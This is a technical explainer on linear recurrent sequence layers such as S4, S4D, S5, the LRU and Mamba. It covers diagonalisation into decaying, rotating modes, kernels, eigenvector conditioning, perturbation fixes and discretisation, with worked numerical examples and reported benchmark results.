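# Splitting linear recurrent layers into independent modes, computing them with parallel scans, and interpreting them

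## What a mode of a linear recurrent layer is

A linear recurrent layer is a component of neural networks that process sequences, such as text, audio or sensor readings. It holds a list of N numbers, its state, and takes in the sequence one step at a time. At every step it multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds a contribution from the new input:

x_k = A x_{k-1} + B u_k

y_k = Re(C x_k) + D u_k

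Here u_k is the input at step k, x_k the state and y_k the output. The state starts at zero. The transition matrix A carries the state from one step to the next, B maps the input into the state, and C maps the state to the output. D passes the current input straight to the output without affecting the state. Re takes the real part, because the state may hold complex numbers.

For a typical matrix A, every number in the state affects every other one at the next step, so no number can be computed without the others. A change of coordinates usually turns the state into a set of separate complex numbers, called modes. Each mode fades at its own rate and rotates at its own frequency, independently of the rest.

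### The layer inside a deep network

An ordinary recurrent neural network applies a nonlinear function, often tanh, to its state at every step. A linear recurrent layer leaves that function out, and on its own it is quite limited. Its output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the weights depend only on how long ago each input arrived. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* that if the input is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, scaled and shifted.

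Deep networks get around this by alternating recurrent layers, which carry information along the sequence, with nonlinear layers that act on each position separately. The output can then depend nonlinearly on past inputs, but the number of nonlinear steps between an early input and a late output equals the number of layers rather than the length of the sequence. Martin and Cundy (2017) pointed this out in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*. The network of Orvieto and colleagues has six such blocks. Each one normalises its input, runs the recurrence, passes the result through a gated linear unit (a nonlinear layer in which one part of the signal scales another) and adds back the block's original input.

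When Orvieto and colleagues removed the tanh nonlinearity from the recurrence in that arrangement and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 50.4% on ListOps, a task of evaluating nested expressions, and from 69.9% to 72.2% on classifying colour images that the network receives pixel by pixel. Gains on two text tasks were smaller. Both versions failed on the two hardest tasks, so making the recurrence linear is not enough to produce a good layer.

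### Eigenvalues, and why they are complex

Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, p and q, and that, with no new input, each step replaces p by 0.8p + 0.1q and q by 0.1p + 0.8q. Updating either number requires the other. Their sum and difference can be updated independently, because each step multiplies p + q by 0.9 and p − q by 0.7. These two quantities contain the same information as p and q, and they are the modes of this system.

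An eigenvector of a matrix A is a direction v that A stretches or shrinks without turning, so A v = λ v, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. The matrix in the example has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.7. Almost every N × N matrix has enough eigenvectors to split the whole state in this way, and an arbitrarily small change to the entries of any other matrix gives it enough.

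There is a catch, which is that many real matrices turn things. A matrix that rotates the plane by a quarter turn leaves no arrow pointing where it pointed before, so it has no real eigenvector. The equation A v = λ v still has solutions, but they are complex: λ = i and λ = −i. Complex numbers fit the job because multiplying by one is itself a scaling and a rotation. Write

λ = r exp(iθ) = r (cos θ + i sin θ).

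Multiplying a point in the complex plane by λ scales its distance from zero by r and rotates it by the angle θ. After l multiplications, the distance has been scaled by r^l and the point has rotated by lθ. So one complex number can replace the real 2 × 2 matrix with rows (r cos θ, −r sin θ) and (r sin θ, r cos θ).

If the original matrix A is real, its complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs. Taking the complex conjugate of A v = λ v, which replaces i with −i, leaves A unchanged and gives A v̄ = λ̄ v̄, where the bar marks the conjugate. So if λ = r exp(iθ) is an eigenvalue, λ̄ = r exp(−iθ) is too, with the same shrinkage and the opposite rotation. Together the two modes describe one shrinking rotation in a real plane, and their imaginary parts cancel when the layer adds their contributions.

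Each member of the pair determines the other, so an implementation needs to store only one. The S5 layer in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) does this, which halves the running time and memory of its recurrence.

### One mode by hand

After the change of coordinates, mode n follows a recurrence between single numbers:

x_{n,k} = λ_n x_{n,k-1} + b_n u_k

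where b_n says how strongly the input enters that mode. Take λ = 0.9 exp(iπ/8), which is roughly 0.83 + 0.34i, set b to 1, and feed in a single 1 followed by zeros. The mode then runs through 1, λ, λ², λ³ and so on.

| Steps since the input | Size | Angle | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0° | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 45° | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 90° | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 135° | −0.376 |
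| 8 | 0.430 | 180° | −0.430 |
| 12 | 0.282 | 270° | 0.000 |
| 16 | 0.185 | 360° | 0.185 |

The decay rate is −ln|λ|, here 0.105 per step. The half-life, the number of steps in which the mode loses half its size, is ln 2 divided by the decay rate, here 6.6 steps. The frequency is the angle of λ, here π/8 radians per step, and the period is 2π divided by that angle, here 16 steps.

If the readout is 1, only the real part of the mode reaches the output. It crosses zero after 4 steps and is most negative (−0.442) after 7, one step before the half turn, because the mode shrinks as it turns. After a full period of 16 steps, the mode has lost more than four fifths of its size, so the output is a bump, a dip and a much smaller second bump. A mode oscillates noticeably for many cycles only when its half-life is several times its period.

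The half-life grows quickly as |λ| approaches 1, from 69 steps at 0.99 to 693 at 0.999. At 1 the mode never fades, and above 1 it grows without limit. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger, 2024) therefore ties long memory to eigenvalues inside the unit circle but very close to it. With an angle of zero the mode is a plain fading sum of past inputs, and with an angle of π it flips sign at every step, giving a period of 2, the fastest oscillation a discrete sequence allows.

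For a continuous-time eigenvalue, the real part sets a mode's decay and the imaginary part sets its frequency, as *TIDES* (Soydan, Bessa and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the discrete recurrence above, the size of λ sets the decay and its angle sets the frequency.

### The kernel as a sum of modes

What does the whole layer do with a single input? An input that arrived l steps ago entered the state through B and has since gone through l multiplications by A. Reading the state with C then gives

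K_l = Re(C A^l B).

This sequence of numbers is the layer's kernel, its response to a single unit input. For a general input sequence, the output at step k is K_0 u_k + K_1 u_{k-1} + K_2 u_{k-2} and so on back to the first input, plus the direct term D u_k. The kernel fully describes how the layer's output depends on past inputs.

With a full matrix, A^l is an opaque object. In the coordinates of the modes it is only the list of powers λ_n^l, and the kernel becomes

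K_l = Re Σ c_n b_n λ_n^l

with c_n the strength at which the output reads mode n. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, read this as a combination of basis functions, one for each mode. The product c_n b_n is the mode weight. It is generally complex. If its size is w and its angle is φ, the mode contributes w r^l cos(θl + φ) to the kernel, so the size of the weight fixes how large the ripple is and the angle fixes where in its cycle the ripple begins.

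The layer's output depends on b_n and c_n only through their product. Doubling b_n and halving c_n doubles the mode's values in the state without changing any output, so a mode with large values isn't necessarily important. Gupta, Gu and Berant (2022), in *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces*, took advantage of this by learning the product directly. Gu and colleagues still found a small but consistent gain from learning b_n as well as c_n, even though this doesn't expand what the layer can compute. When a layer has several input and output channels, a mode has one weight for each input-output pair, and all of these weights share the same λ_n.

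The code for Gu and colleagues' S4D layer stores one mode of each conjugate pair and doubles the real part of the sum to account for the other. The Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) of Orvieto and colleagues takes the real part without doubling it. Two implementations can therefore compute the same kernel with stored weights that differ by a factor of two. The formula above sums over the stored modes, and the weight includes any doubling.

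### What "independent" means

Modes are independent in the sense that no mode's update contains the value of another mode. *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (Zucchet, Meier and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this definition. Because the parameters of one mode never affect the state of another, the paper's method can compute exact gradients for a single layer while the sequence is still coming in, using about twice the memory and computation of just running the layer. For a general recurrent network, the memory that the same method needs grows with the cube of the number of units.

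This is much weaker than statistical independence. The same input drives all the modes, and two modes with similar eigenvalues will have nearly proportional values on any sequence.

The readout also doesn't keep the modes independent, because it adds them together. For example, suppose two modes that do not rotate have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 and weights 1 and −1. Each responds most strongly at the moment of the input and then fades. Their sum l steps after the input, 0.9^l − 0.8^l, starts at zero, peaks at 0.27 after six steps and then declines, so the layer has a delayed response even though neither mode does. Stacking layers mixes the modes further, since every mode in the first layer may contribute to the input of a mode in the second. Zucchet and colleagues say that their independence assumption fails when layers are stacked, and they use an approximate gradient instead.

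### History and present use

Martin and Cundy showed in 2017 that recurrences with a diagonal transition matrix could train quickly on long sequences by using a parallel scan, an algorithm that computes all the states together instead of one after another. Their coefficients were mostly gates, real numbers between 0 and 1 that changed with the input, rather than the fixed complex numbers that produce rotating modes. Complex modes came from separate work. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) built the S4 layer around a special matrix designed for remembering a signal's history. Diagonalising this matrix involved numbers too large to compute with, so S4 used a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank correction. It was the first model to solve Path-X, a task with sequences of 16,384 steps on which earlier models had done no better than chance. In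 2022, Gupta and colleagues dropped the correction. Their layer, DSS, averaged 81.9% on the Long Range Arena, the benchmark that includes Path-X, against 80.2% for their own run of S4. The S4D paper, from the same year, simplified the computation and explained why dropping the correction had worked. S5 replaced S4's many one-channel systems with a single system for all channels and ran it with a parallel scan. In 2023, Orvieto and colleagues reached comparable accuracy with the LRU, which they developed from an ordinary recurrent network without the special matrix or the continuous-time theory behind it.

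The most prominent recurrent layers in 2026 are selective, meaning that some of the quantities that are fixed in S4D, S5 and the LRU depend on the current input. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) reports that two selective layers, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, are now used in large hybrid language models that match pure Transformers while being much more efficient. Mamba-2 has the simplest kind of diagonal transition matrix, the identity multiplied by a single number between 0 and 1 that is computed from the current token. Every coordinate of the state therefore decays at the same rate, and none rotates.

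Mamba-3 restores the rotation, and the effect is easy to see on small test problems. For example, a state can track whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by making a half turn at every 1. There is no obvious way to do this with a state that can only decay. In experiments by Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-3 solved arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without rotation did no better than guessing.

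Layers with fixed complex modes are still used for time series, especially irregular ones, where the recurrence can use the actual gap between two measurements as its time step. They no longer perform best on average. Across six classification datasets, Soydan and colleagues list averages of 61.8% for S5 and 61.7% for the LRU, compared with 64.7% for Mamba-3 and 66.1% for their own selective layer. S5 and the LRU each scored highest on one dataset, though with error margins of several points.

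Whether a layer is fixed or selective affects how its modes can be interpreted. In a selective layer, λ can change at every step, so the power λ^l is replaced by a product of l values of λ, one for each step. The mode then has a range of half-lives and periods that depends on the input, rather than a single half-life and period.

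## Diagonalising a recurrence given as a full matrix

A linear recurrence often has a full transition matrix A, for example one drawn at random or learned without restrictions on its entries. Converting the recurrence into independent modes takes four steps.

1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A. Place the eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix P and the eigenvalues along the diagonal of a matrix Λ, so that A = PΛP⁻¹.
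2. Replace B by P⁻¹B and C by CP. The entries of P⁻¹B are the input strengths b_n, and the entries of CP are the readout strengths c_n. D stays as it was.
3. Run the N scalar recurrences x_{n,k} = λ_n x_{n,k-1} + b_n u_k. The output is the sum of all the c_n x_{n,k}, plus D u_k.
4. Compute the kernel from the original matrices, C A^l B, and from the modes, Σ c_n b_n λ_n^l. Check that the two agree over the full length of the sequences.

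To see why the output stays the same, write z_k = P⁻¹x_k for the state in the new coordinates. Multiplying the update by P⁻¹ gives

z_k = P⁻¹AP z_{k-1} + P⁻¹B u_k = Λ z_{k-1} + P⁻¹B u_k,

and since x_k = P z_k, the readout C x_k becomes CP z_k. In the kernel, P and P⁻¹ cancel:

(CP) Λ^l (P⁻¹B) = C (PΛP⁻¹)^l B = C A^l B.

The cancellation works for any invertible P, as Gu and colleagues prove in Lemma 3.1 of the S4 paper. Building P from eigenvectors makes the new matrix diagonal. A single coordinate of a full-matrix state has little meaning of its own, because a change of basis can turn it into almost any mixture of the others without affecting the output. But if the eigenvalues are all different, they and the mode weights c_n b_n are the same for every starting basis.

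The final check is useful because it's easy to write P where P⁻¹ belongs. Orvieto and colleagues mistakenly print the new readout as CP⁻¹ instead of CP. In *Fast Linear Reservoirs via Diagonalization* (2026), de Coudenhove, Bendi-Ouis and colleagues write the state as a row instead of a column, so P and P⁻¹ swap places throughout.

Their paper applies the procedure to linear echo state networks, which keep a random recurrent matrix fixed and train only the readout. Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of N³ operations but is done only once, and each state update then takes on the order of N operations instead of N². The method can also convert a network that already has a trained readout. When predicting the next value of a sum of five sine waves, diagonalised networks with 100 units had an average error of 4.0 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ for the originals. With twelve waves,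 the errors were 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ respectively. The two versions are the same model in exact arithmetic, so rounding is a likely cause of the difference, which is too small to matter in most uses.

### Real blocks instead of complex numbers

A real matrix usually has some complex eigenvalues, but the conversion doesn't require complex arithmetic. Take a conjugate pair a ± ib, and let v be the eigenvector for a + ib. Instead of v and its conjugate, use the real vectors Re v and −Im v as two columns of P. Splitting A v = (a + ib) v into real and imaginary parts shows that A acts on these two columns through the 2 × 2 block with rows

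(a, −b) and (b, a).

The new transition matrix has one such block for each conjugate pair and a single entry for each real eigenvalue, with zeros everywhere else. Each block applies the shrinking rotation given by its pair of complex eigenvalues.

Multiplying by the block takes the same arithmetic as multiplying by the complex number, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. The signs need care in an implementation, because using Im v in place of −Im v swaps the two off-diagonal entries. Orvieto and colleagues' appendix pairs Im v with the signs that are correct for −Im v.

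### Too few eigenvectors

The first step can fail. Consider the matrix

A = [[λ, 1], [0, λ]],

where each inner bracket is a row. It is called a Jordan block. The equation A v = λ v forces the second entry of v to be zero, so every eigenvector is a multiple of (1, 0). Two columns that are multiples of each other don't make an invertible P, and A has no diagonal form. Matrices with too few eigenvectors are called defective.

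The powers of the block show what modes cannot reproduce:

A^k = [[λ^k, k λ^(k-1)], [0, λ^k]].

The top right entry is k λ^(k-1), which no sum of pure powers with fixed weights can equal. With λ = 0.9, this entry starts at 0, rises to 3.87 at steps 9 and 10, and then decays.

A matrix whose entries are drawn independently from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly defective. *ParalESN* (Pinna, Lagomarsini and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that, with probability 1, a random dense linear recurrence can be replaced by a complex diagonal one that gives the same output for every input.

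That argument doesn't cover sparse matrices, because their many exact zeros don't come from a continuous distribution. For example, the matrix for a chain of units, each passing its value only to the next, has zero as its only eigenvalue and only one eigenvector, however long the chain. De Coudenhove and colleagues found that diagonalisation has problems when the recurrent matrix has extremely few connections.

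### Nearly parallel eigenvectors

A matrix can have a full set of eigenvectors and still be a poor candidate for diagonalisation. Take

A = [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.8]], B = (0, 1), C = (1, 0).

The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, −0.1). These point in almost the same direction, with an angle of less than 6° between them. Following the procedure gives P⁻¹B = (10, −10) and CP = (1, 1), so the kernel is

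K_k = 10 · 0.9^k − 10 · 0.8^k.

| Step k | First mode | Second mode | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | −10.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 9.00 | −8.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7.29 | −5.12 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 5.31 | −2.62 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 3.49 | −1.07 | 2.41 |
| 20 | 1.22 | −0.12 | 1.10 |

Each mode starts at size 10, but the output never exceeds 2.7. The two modes mostly cancel, so deleting either one would change the output by more than the output's size. Rescaling the eigenvectors doesn't reduce this cancellation, because the mode weights stay at 10 and −10.

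The magnitude of each weight here is the off-diagonal entry, 1, divided by the gap between the eigenvalues, 0.1. Replacing 0.8 with 0.89 shrinks the gap to 0.01, so the weights become 100 and −100. The output changes much less and now peaks at 3.7. As the gap approaches zero, the weights grow without limit, while the kernel approaches k · 0.9^(k-1), the response of the Jordan block. The layer remains well behaved throughout, but it can't be split into independent modes once the eigenvalues are equal.

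The usual measure of this problem is the condition number of P,

κ(P) = ‖P‖ ‖P⁻¹‖,

where ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P stretches any vector. Perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1 give κ(P) = 1, and the number grows as the eigenvectors close in on one another. With eigenvectors of length 1, it is about 20 in the first example and 200 in the second.

Rescaling the eigenvectors changes κ(P), so *Gaussian Regularization of the Pseudospectrum and Davies' Conjecture* (Banks, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) uses the smallest value that any valid P achieves. This minimum is 1 for a normal matrix, meaning one with perpendicular eigenvectors, and infinite for a defective one. The paper notes that if a computer works to a relative precision of ε, results obtained through P may be off by about κ(P) ε. For ordinary 32-bit numbers, ε is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so an eigenvalue gap of one millionth in the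 example above would allow an error of around 0.1 in an output that peaks below 4.

The condition number also limits how far a layer's response can depart from simple decay. If B and C have length 1 and ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue, the kernel after k steps is at most κ(P) ρ^k. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) derives this kind of bound for a training algorithm whose updates follow a similar recurrence. The response of a normal matrix never exceeds ρ^k, but the response of other matrices can grow at first even though every mode is shrinking. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) estimates that this growth can last on the order of log κ(P) / log(1/ρ) steps. In the first example, this estimate gives 28 steps, and the output stays below 1 after step 21.

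### S4's HiPPO matrix

This problem shaped early work on these layers. S4 uses the HiPPO matrix to remember a signal's history. Gu and colleagues wanted to diagonalise it, and Lemma 3.2 of the S4 paper gives the matrix that does so. Its entries are the binomial coefficients "i + j choose i − j", and the largest grow roughly as 2^(4N/3), where N is the state size. When N is 64, some exceed 10²⁴, but a 64-bit number carries only about 16 significant digits. S4 defines its matrix in continuous time, but converting it to discrete steps leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so the discrete matrix has the same problem.

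The eigenvalues of the HiPPO matrix are evenly spaced at −1, −2, −3, ..., −N. The matrix is still hard to diagonalise because its entries below the diagonal are large compared with the gaps between eigenvalues. A check for nearly equal eigenvalues would therefore miss one of the worst cases in the literature.

In the S4D paper, Gu and colleagues tested whether a layer could keep these eigenvalues and learn suitable weights in training. Its accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower on classifying images pixel by pixel, and about 10 points lower on recognising spoken words, than with a complex diagonal matrix from the same paper. The layer has the same eigenvalues as S4 and can match it in exact arithmetic, but the two can train very differently. Reproducing S4's kernels would take enormous weights that cancel, and the layer starts with weights of ordinary size.

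### Dropping the low-rank part

The HiPPO matrix equals a normal matrix minus a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single row. The normal part has perpendicular eigenvectors, so diagonalising it is numerically stable. S4 keeps the rank-one part as a correction, while DSS, S4D and S5 leave it out.

Gu and colleagues proved that if we drop the low-rank part of the HiPPO matrix and halve the input vector B, the functions from which the layer builds its kernels approach those of the full matrix as the state size N goes to infinity. This result depends on HiPPO's particular structure and does not hold for diagonal-plus-low-rank matrices in general.

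Real layers have a finite N, so the two layers' outputs can still differ. *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization* (Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any fixed, sufficiently smooth input, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/N. It also proved that for every N, some input makes the outputs differ by an amount that doesn't shrink as N grows. This happens because the strength of the diagonal layer's response spikes at a series of frequencies, while S4's varies smoothly with frequency.

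To see whether the spikes matter after training, Yu and colleagues trained both kinds of layer to estimate the frequency and amplitude of sine waves with frequencies up to 80, then tested them on frequencies up to 100. The diagonal layer, S4D, has a spike near frequency 83. Above 80, its estimate of the amplitude fell as the true amplitude rose from 0 to 1, and ended below −4, while S4 extrapolated much better.

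### Perturbing before diagonalising

Another remedy, proposed by E. B. Davies, is to add a small matrix E to A and diagonalise A + E instead. The total error is then roughly κ(P) ε + ‖E‖, where P holds the eigenvectors of A + E. A larger E makes the eigenvectors better conditioned but makes A + E a less accurate approximation of A.

Banks and colleagues proved that the trade is a good one. For any N × N matrix A and any δ between 0 and 1, there is an E no larger than δ‖A‖ for which A + E has an eigenvector condition number of at most

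4 N^(3/2) (1 + 1/δ).

The best previous bound was (N/δ)^((N-1)/2). For N = 64 and δ = 0.1, the new bound is about 23,000, which 64-bit arithmetic handles easily. The proof adds random Gaussian noise to A, so a usable E is easy to find.

Yu and colleagues applied the idea to the HiPPO matrix and called it perturb-then-diagonalise (PTD). They chose E by gradient descent, penalising both the condition number and the size of E. They proved that if ‖E‖ is at most ε and the input and readout vectors have length 1, the response to a sine wave of any frequency changes by at most about (2 ln N + 4)ε, which is about 12ε for N = 64.

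This guarantee is weak for the perturbations used in practice, because ε is an absolute size and the HiPPO matrix is large. Its norm is at least N²/2, or about 2,000 for N = 64. In the PTD experiments, perturbations between 1% and 100% of the matrix's size worked best. Even at 1%, the bound is around 250, while the original layer's response never exceeds 2 under the same scaling. The support for perturbations of this size therefore comes from the experiments.

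On the Long Range Arena, Yu and colleagues list these accuracies, in percent:

| Layer | Average of six tasks | Path-X |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 86.09 | 96.35 |
| S4D | 84.89 | 91.95 |
| S4D architecture with PTD | 86.58 | 96.39 |
| S5 | 87.46 | 98.58 |
| S5 architecture with PTD | 87.61 | 98.52 |

PTD makes almost no difference to S5. It helps S4D more, mainly on Path-X, but tuning may explain some of that gain, since Orvieto and colleagues reached 97.5% there with their own run of S4D. The evidence on robustness is clearer. When Yu and colleagues added 10% sinusoidal noise to test images, at frequencies near the spikes, S4D failed to generalise but the PTD version still generalised. They chose this noise to make S4D fail, and they point out that the sensitive frequencies become sparser as N grows, so ordinary noise should do less harm.

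Perturbation is also a routine safeguard in code. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that checks for eigenvalues less than 10⁻¹⁰ apart and, if it finds any, adds Gaussian noise scaled by 10⁻⁶ before diagonalising. This handles exactly repeated eigenvalues, but the check would not flag the HiPPO matrix, whose eigenvalues are further apart than the threshold.

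Perturbation keeps the layer's response close to the original, but it may change the individual modes considerably, which is a serious drawback for interpreting them. Yu and colleagues state that the eigenvalues of the perturbed HiPPO matrix do not approximate those of the original.

For example, changing the zero in the bottom left corner of the Jordan block for 0.9 to 0.0001 gives eigenvalues of 0.91 and 0.89, which are two fading modes with half-lives of 7.3 and 5.9 steps. Changing it to −0.0001 gives 0.9 ± 0.01i, a rotating pair with a period of 565 steps. With the same B and C as before, neither kernel differs from the original by more than 0.03, against a peak of 3.87. So whether this layer "contains an oscillation" depends on the sign of a change that hardly affects its output. When P has a large condition number, half-lives and periods aren't reliable descriptions of the layer's behaviour.

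### Transition matrices that change at every step

All of this assumes that A is the same at every step. If step k uses its own matrix A_k, its matrix in fixed new coordinates is P⁻¹A_kP, so the modes stay separate only if one P diagonalises every A_k. Diagonal matrices can be multiplied in either order with the same result, so such a P can exist only if the original matrices also commute, meaning that A_j A_k = A_k A_j for every pair of steps, as *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) points out. Conversely, by a standard result of linear algebra, diagonalisable matrices that all commute share such a P.

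Using a different P at each step doesn't solve this problem, because moving from one step's coordinates to the next requires multiplying by P_k⁻¹P_{k-1}, which is generally a full matrix and mixes the modes again.

Many useful operations don't commute. For example, swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two gives a different arrangement from doing the swaps in the opposite order. A layer that represents these swaps as matrices acting on its state can't have independent modes. Varying the time step doesn't prevent independent modes, however, because the matrices exp(Δ_k A) all have the eigenvectors of A.

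Selective layers such as Mamba avoid the problem by design. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) gives Mamba's transition matrix as exp(Δ(x) Λ), where Λ is a fixed diagonal matrix and only the step Δ(x) depends on the input x. This matrix is diagonal at every step, with real entries between 0 and 1. Mamba-3 uses rotations that depend on the input, but it always applies them as 2 × 2 blocks on the same pairs of coordinates. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) shows that real matrices can all be diagonalised in the same complex basis exactly when one fixed real basis reduces them all to such blocks and single real entries along the diagonal. Mamba-3 therefore still has separate complex modes, although their decay and rotation change from token to token.

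## Building the modes in continuous time with S4D

S4D avoids the difficulties of diagonalising a full matrix by never having one. Its transition matrix is diagonal from the start, and training adjusts the diagonal entries directly. The entries describe modes in continuous time, in which the state changes smoothly instead of in steps:

x'(t) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x'(t) is the rate of change of the state. With a diagonal A, each mode has its own equation:

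x_n'(t) = a_n x_n(t) + b_n u(t)

We can write a_n as −α_n + iω_n. With no input, the mode's magnitude decays in proportion to exp(−α_n t), and its phase advances by ω_n radians per unit of time.

### From continuous time to steps

A sequence gives the input only at separate steps. The discretisation step Δ sets how much continuous time passes between them, and a discretisation formula turns a_n into the eigenvalue λ_n of the recurrence.

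The zero-order hold treats the input as constant during each step. Solving the equation over one step gives

x_{n,k} = exp(Δ a_n) x_{n,k-1} + ((exp(Δ a_n) − 1) / a_n) b_n u_k

so λ_n = exp(Δ a_n). The factor in front of b_n u_k is the integral of exp(a_n s) from 0 to Δ, which is close to Δ for slow modes.

The bilinear formula instead averages the mode's values at the two ends of the step:

x_{n,k} − x_{n,k-1} = Δ a_n (x_{n,k} + x_{n,k-1}) / 2 + Δ b_n u_k

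Solving for x_{n,k} gives λ_n = (1 + Δ a_n/2) / (1 − Δ a_n/2) and an input factor of Δ / (1 − Δ a_n/2). For a_n = −0.5 + 4πi and Δ = 0.01, the two formulas give half-lives and periods that differ by less than half a percent. The difference is larger for fast modes, as the discussion of aliasing below shows.

S4D works with either the bilinear formula or the zero-order hold. Gu and colleagues use the bilinear formula in their standard version, but Amo Alonso and colleagues list S4D with the zero-order hold. Anyone calculating half-lives from a trained layer should check which formula its code uses.

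The input factor is constant for each mode, so the mode weights could absorb it, but it still matters in training. When Gupta and colleagues left it out of a version of DSS, accuracy on Path-X fell from 85.6% to chance.

### Choosing the parameters

If the real part of a_n becomes positive, the mode grows without limit. S4D prevents this by learning a number p_n and setting a_n = −exp(p_n) + iω_n. The real part is then negative for every p_n, so |λ_n| is below 1 under both formulas.

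One version of DSS uses the same exponential. Another leaves the real part free and applies a softmax, dividing each mode's powers by their sum over the sequence. This keeps a growing mode bounded, and such a mode responds most strongly to the earliest inputs. Some real parts became positive when Gupta and colleagues trained this version on ListOps and speech. However, the division ties the layer to one sequence length, and the code needs a correction because the sum of complex powers can be zero.

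S4D initializes every input weight b_n to 1 and can train it or keep it fixed. DSS learns only the product c_n b_n, which is equivalent to fixing b_n at 1.

S4D stores one mode from each conjugate pair, so a state size of N = 64 means 32 complex modes. DSS with N = 64 stores 64 complex modes, which come from a 128 × 128 matrix, so it has twice as many modes as S4D at the same nominal N.

**The kernel.** S4D computes the kernel by multiplying the row of mode weights by a table of powers. For two modes and four steps, this is

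[w_1, w_2] × [[1, λ_1, λ_1², λ_1³], [1, λ_2, λ_2², λ_2³]]

where w_n is the mode weight, including the input factor. A table of this form is a Vandermonde matrix. The kernel is the real part of the result.

With 32 modes and 16,384 steps, the table has about half a million entries per channel. A program for a graphics processor can add up the terms as it generates them, without storing the table. Gu and colleagues show that computing the kernel has the same theoretical complexity as computing S4's more elaborate one, so S4D's main advantage here is simplicity, as its kernel takes two lines of code. The layer then convolves the kernel with the input, usually by a fast Fourier transform.

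S5 makes several of these choices differently:

| | DSS | S4D | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | One per channel | One per channel | One for all channels |
| Discretisation | Zero-order hold | Either formula | Zero-order hold |
| Input weights | Part of the product c_n b_n | Start at 1, trainable | Trainable, one per mode and channel |
| Step Δ | One per channel | One per channel | One per mode |
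| Computation | Kernel | Kernel | Parallel scan |

When Smith and colleagues gave each mode in a small S5 its own Δ instead of sharing one, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.0% on image classification and from 96.6% to 97.5% on Path-X. The extra parameters seem redundant, because λ_n depends only on the product Δ_n a_n and training can already change a_n, but Smith and colleagues suggest that drawing many initial values of Δ makes a poor initialization less likely.

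### The starting eigenvalues

Gu and colleagues propose three sets of starting values, all with a real part of −1/2:

- S4D-Lin spaces the frequencies evenly: a_n = −1/2 + iπn.
- S4D-Inv uses an inverse law: a_n = −1/2 + i(N/π)(N/(2n+1) − 1).
- S4D-LegS uses the eigenvalues of the normal part of the HiPPO matrix, which a computer has to find numerically.

S4D-Inv approximates S4D-LegS. Gu and colleagues found numerically that the largest frequency in S4D-LegS is close to N²/π and that the others fall off roughly as 1/n. They state this pattern as a conjecture.

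The two formulas give very different ranges. For N = 64, n runs from 0 to 31:

| n | ω_n in S4D-Lin | ω_n in S4D-Inv |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,283 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 414 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 124 |
| 16 | 50.3 | 19.1 |
| 31 | 97.4 | 0.3 |

S4D-Inv has a few very fast modes and many slow ones, and its numbering starts with the fastest.

### Why the diagonal part of HiPPO is enough

Gu and colleagues prove that S4D-LegS approaches S4 as the state size grows. Their proof relies on a coincidence between the low-rank part of the HiPPO matrix and the input vector.

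Call the normal part A_N. The HiPPO matrix is then A = A_N − ½BBᵀ, where B is HiPPO's own input vector and Bᵀ is the same vector written as a row. The state x(t) holds coefficients from which one can reconstruct the input's history. With infinitely many coefficients, reconstructing the input at the present moment gives u(t) = Bᵀx(t). Split the input term into two halves and replace u in one of them:

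x' = Ax + Bu

= Ax + ½B(Bᵀx) + ½Bu

= A_N x + ½Bu

The half of the input that comes from memory exactly cancels the low-rank part, but it would not cancel a different low-rank part. When Gu and colleagues added random rank-one matrices to HiPPO, the kernels changed completely.

The argument holds only if the input is smooth enough for the memory to recover its present value. Yu and colleagues show that the two systems' outputs do not converge as N grows if the input is an infinitely brief impulse. But the zero-order hold turns a single unit input into a pulse of width Δ, whose frequency content falls off fast enough to meet the conditions of their convergence theorem.

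At finite N, the diagonal layer's kernels are a noisy version of S4's under the zero-order hold, while the bilinear formula smooths them into a close match. Gu and colleagues did not explain this difference.

### What changing Δ does

Take S4D-Lin with Δ = 0.01 and the zero-order hold. The eigenvalues are

λ_n = exp(−0.005 + 0.01πn i)

Every mode decays at a rate of 0.005 per step, so its half-life is ln 2 / 0.005, or about 139 steps. Mode n turns by 0.01πn radians per step, so its period is 200/n steps. Mode 4 has a period of 50 steps, and mode 0 doesn't oscillate.

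Changing Δ rescales both quantities:

| Δ | Half-life of every mode | Period of mode 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,386 steps | 500 steps |
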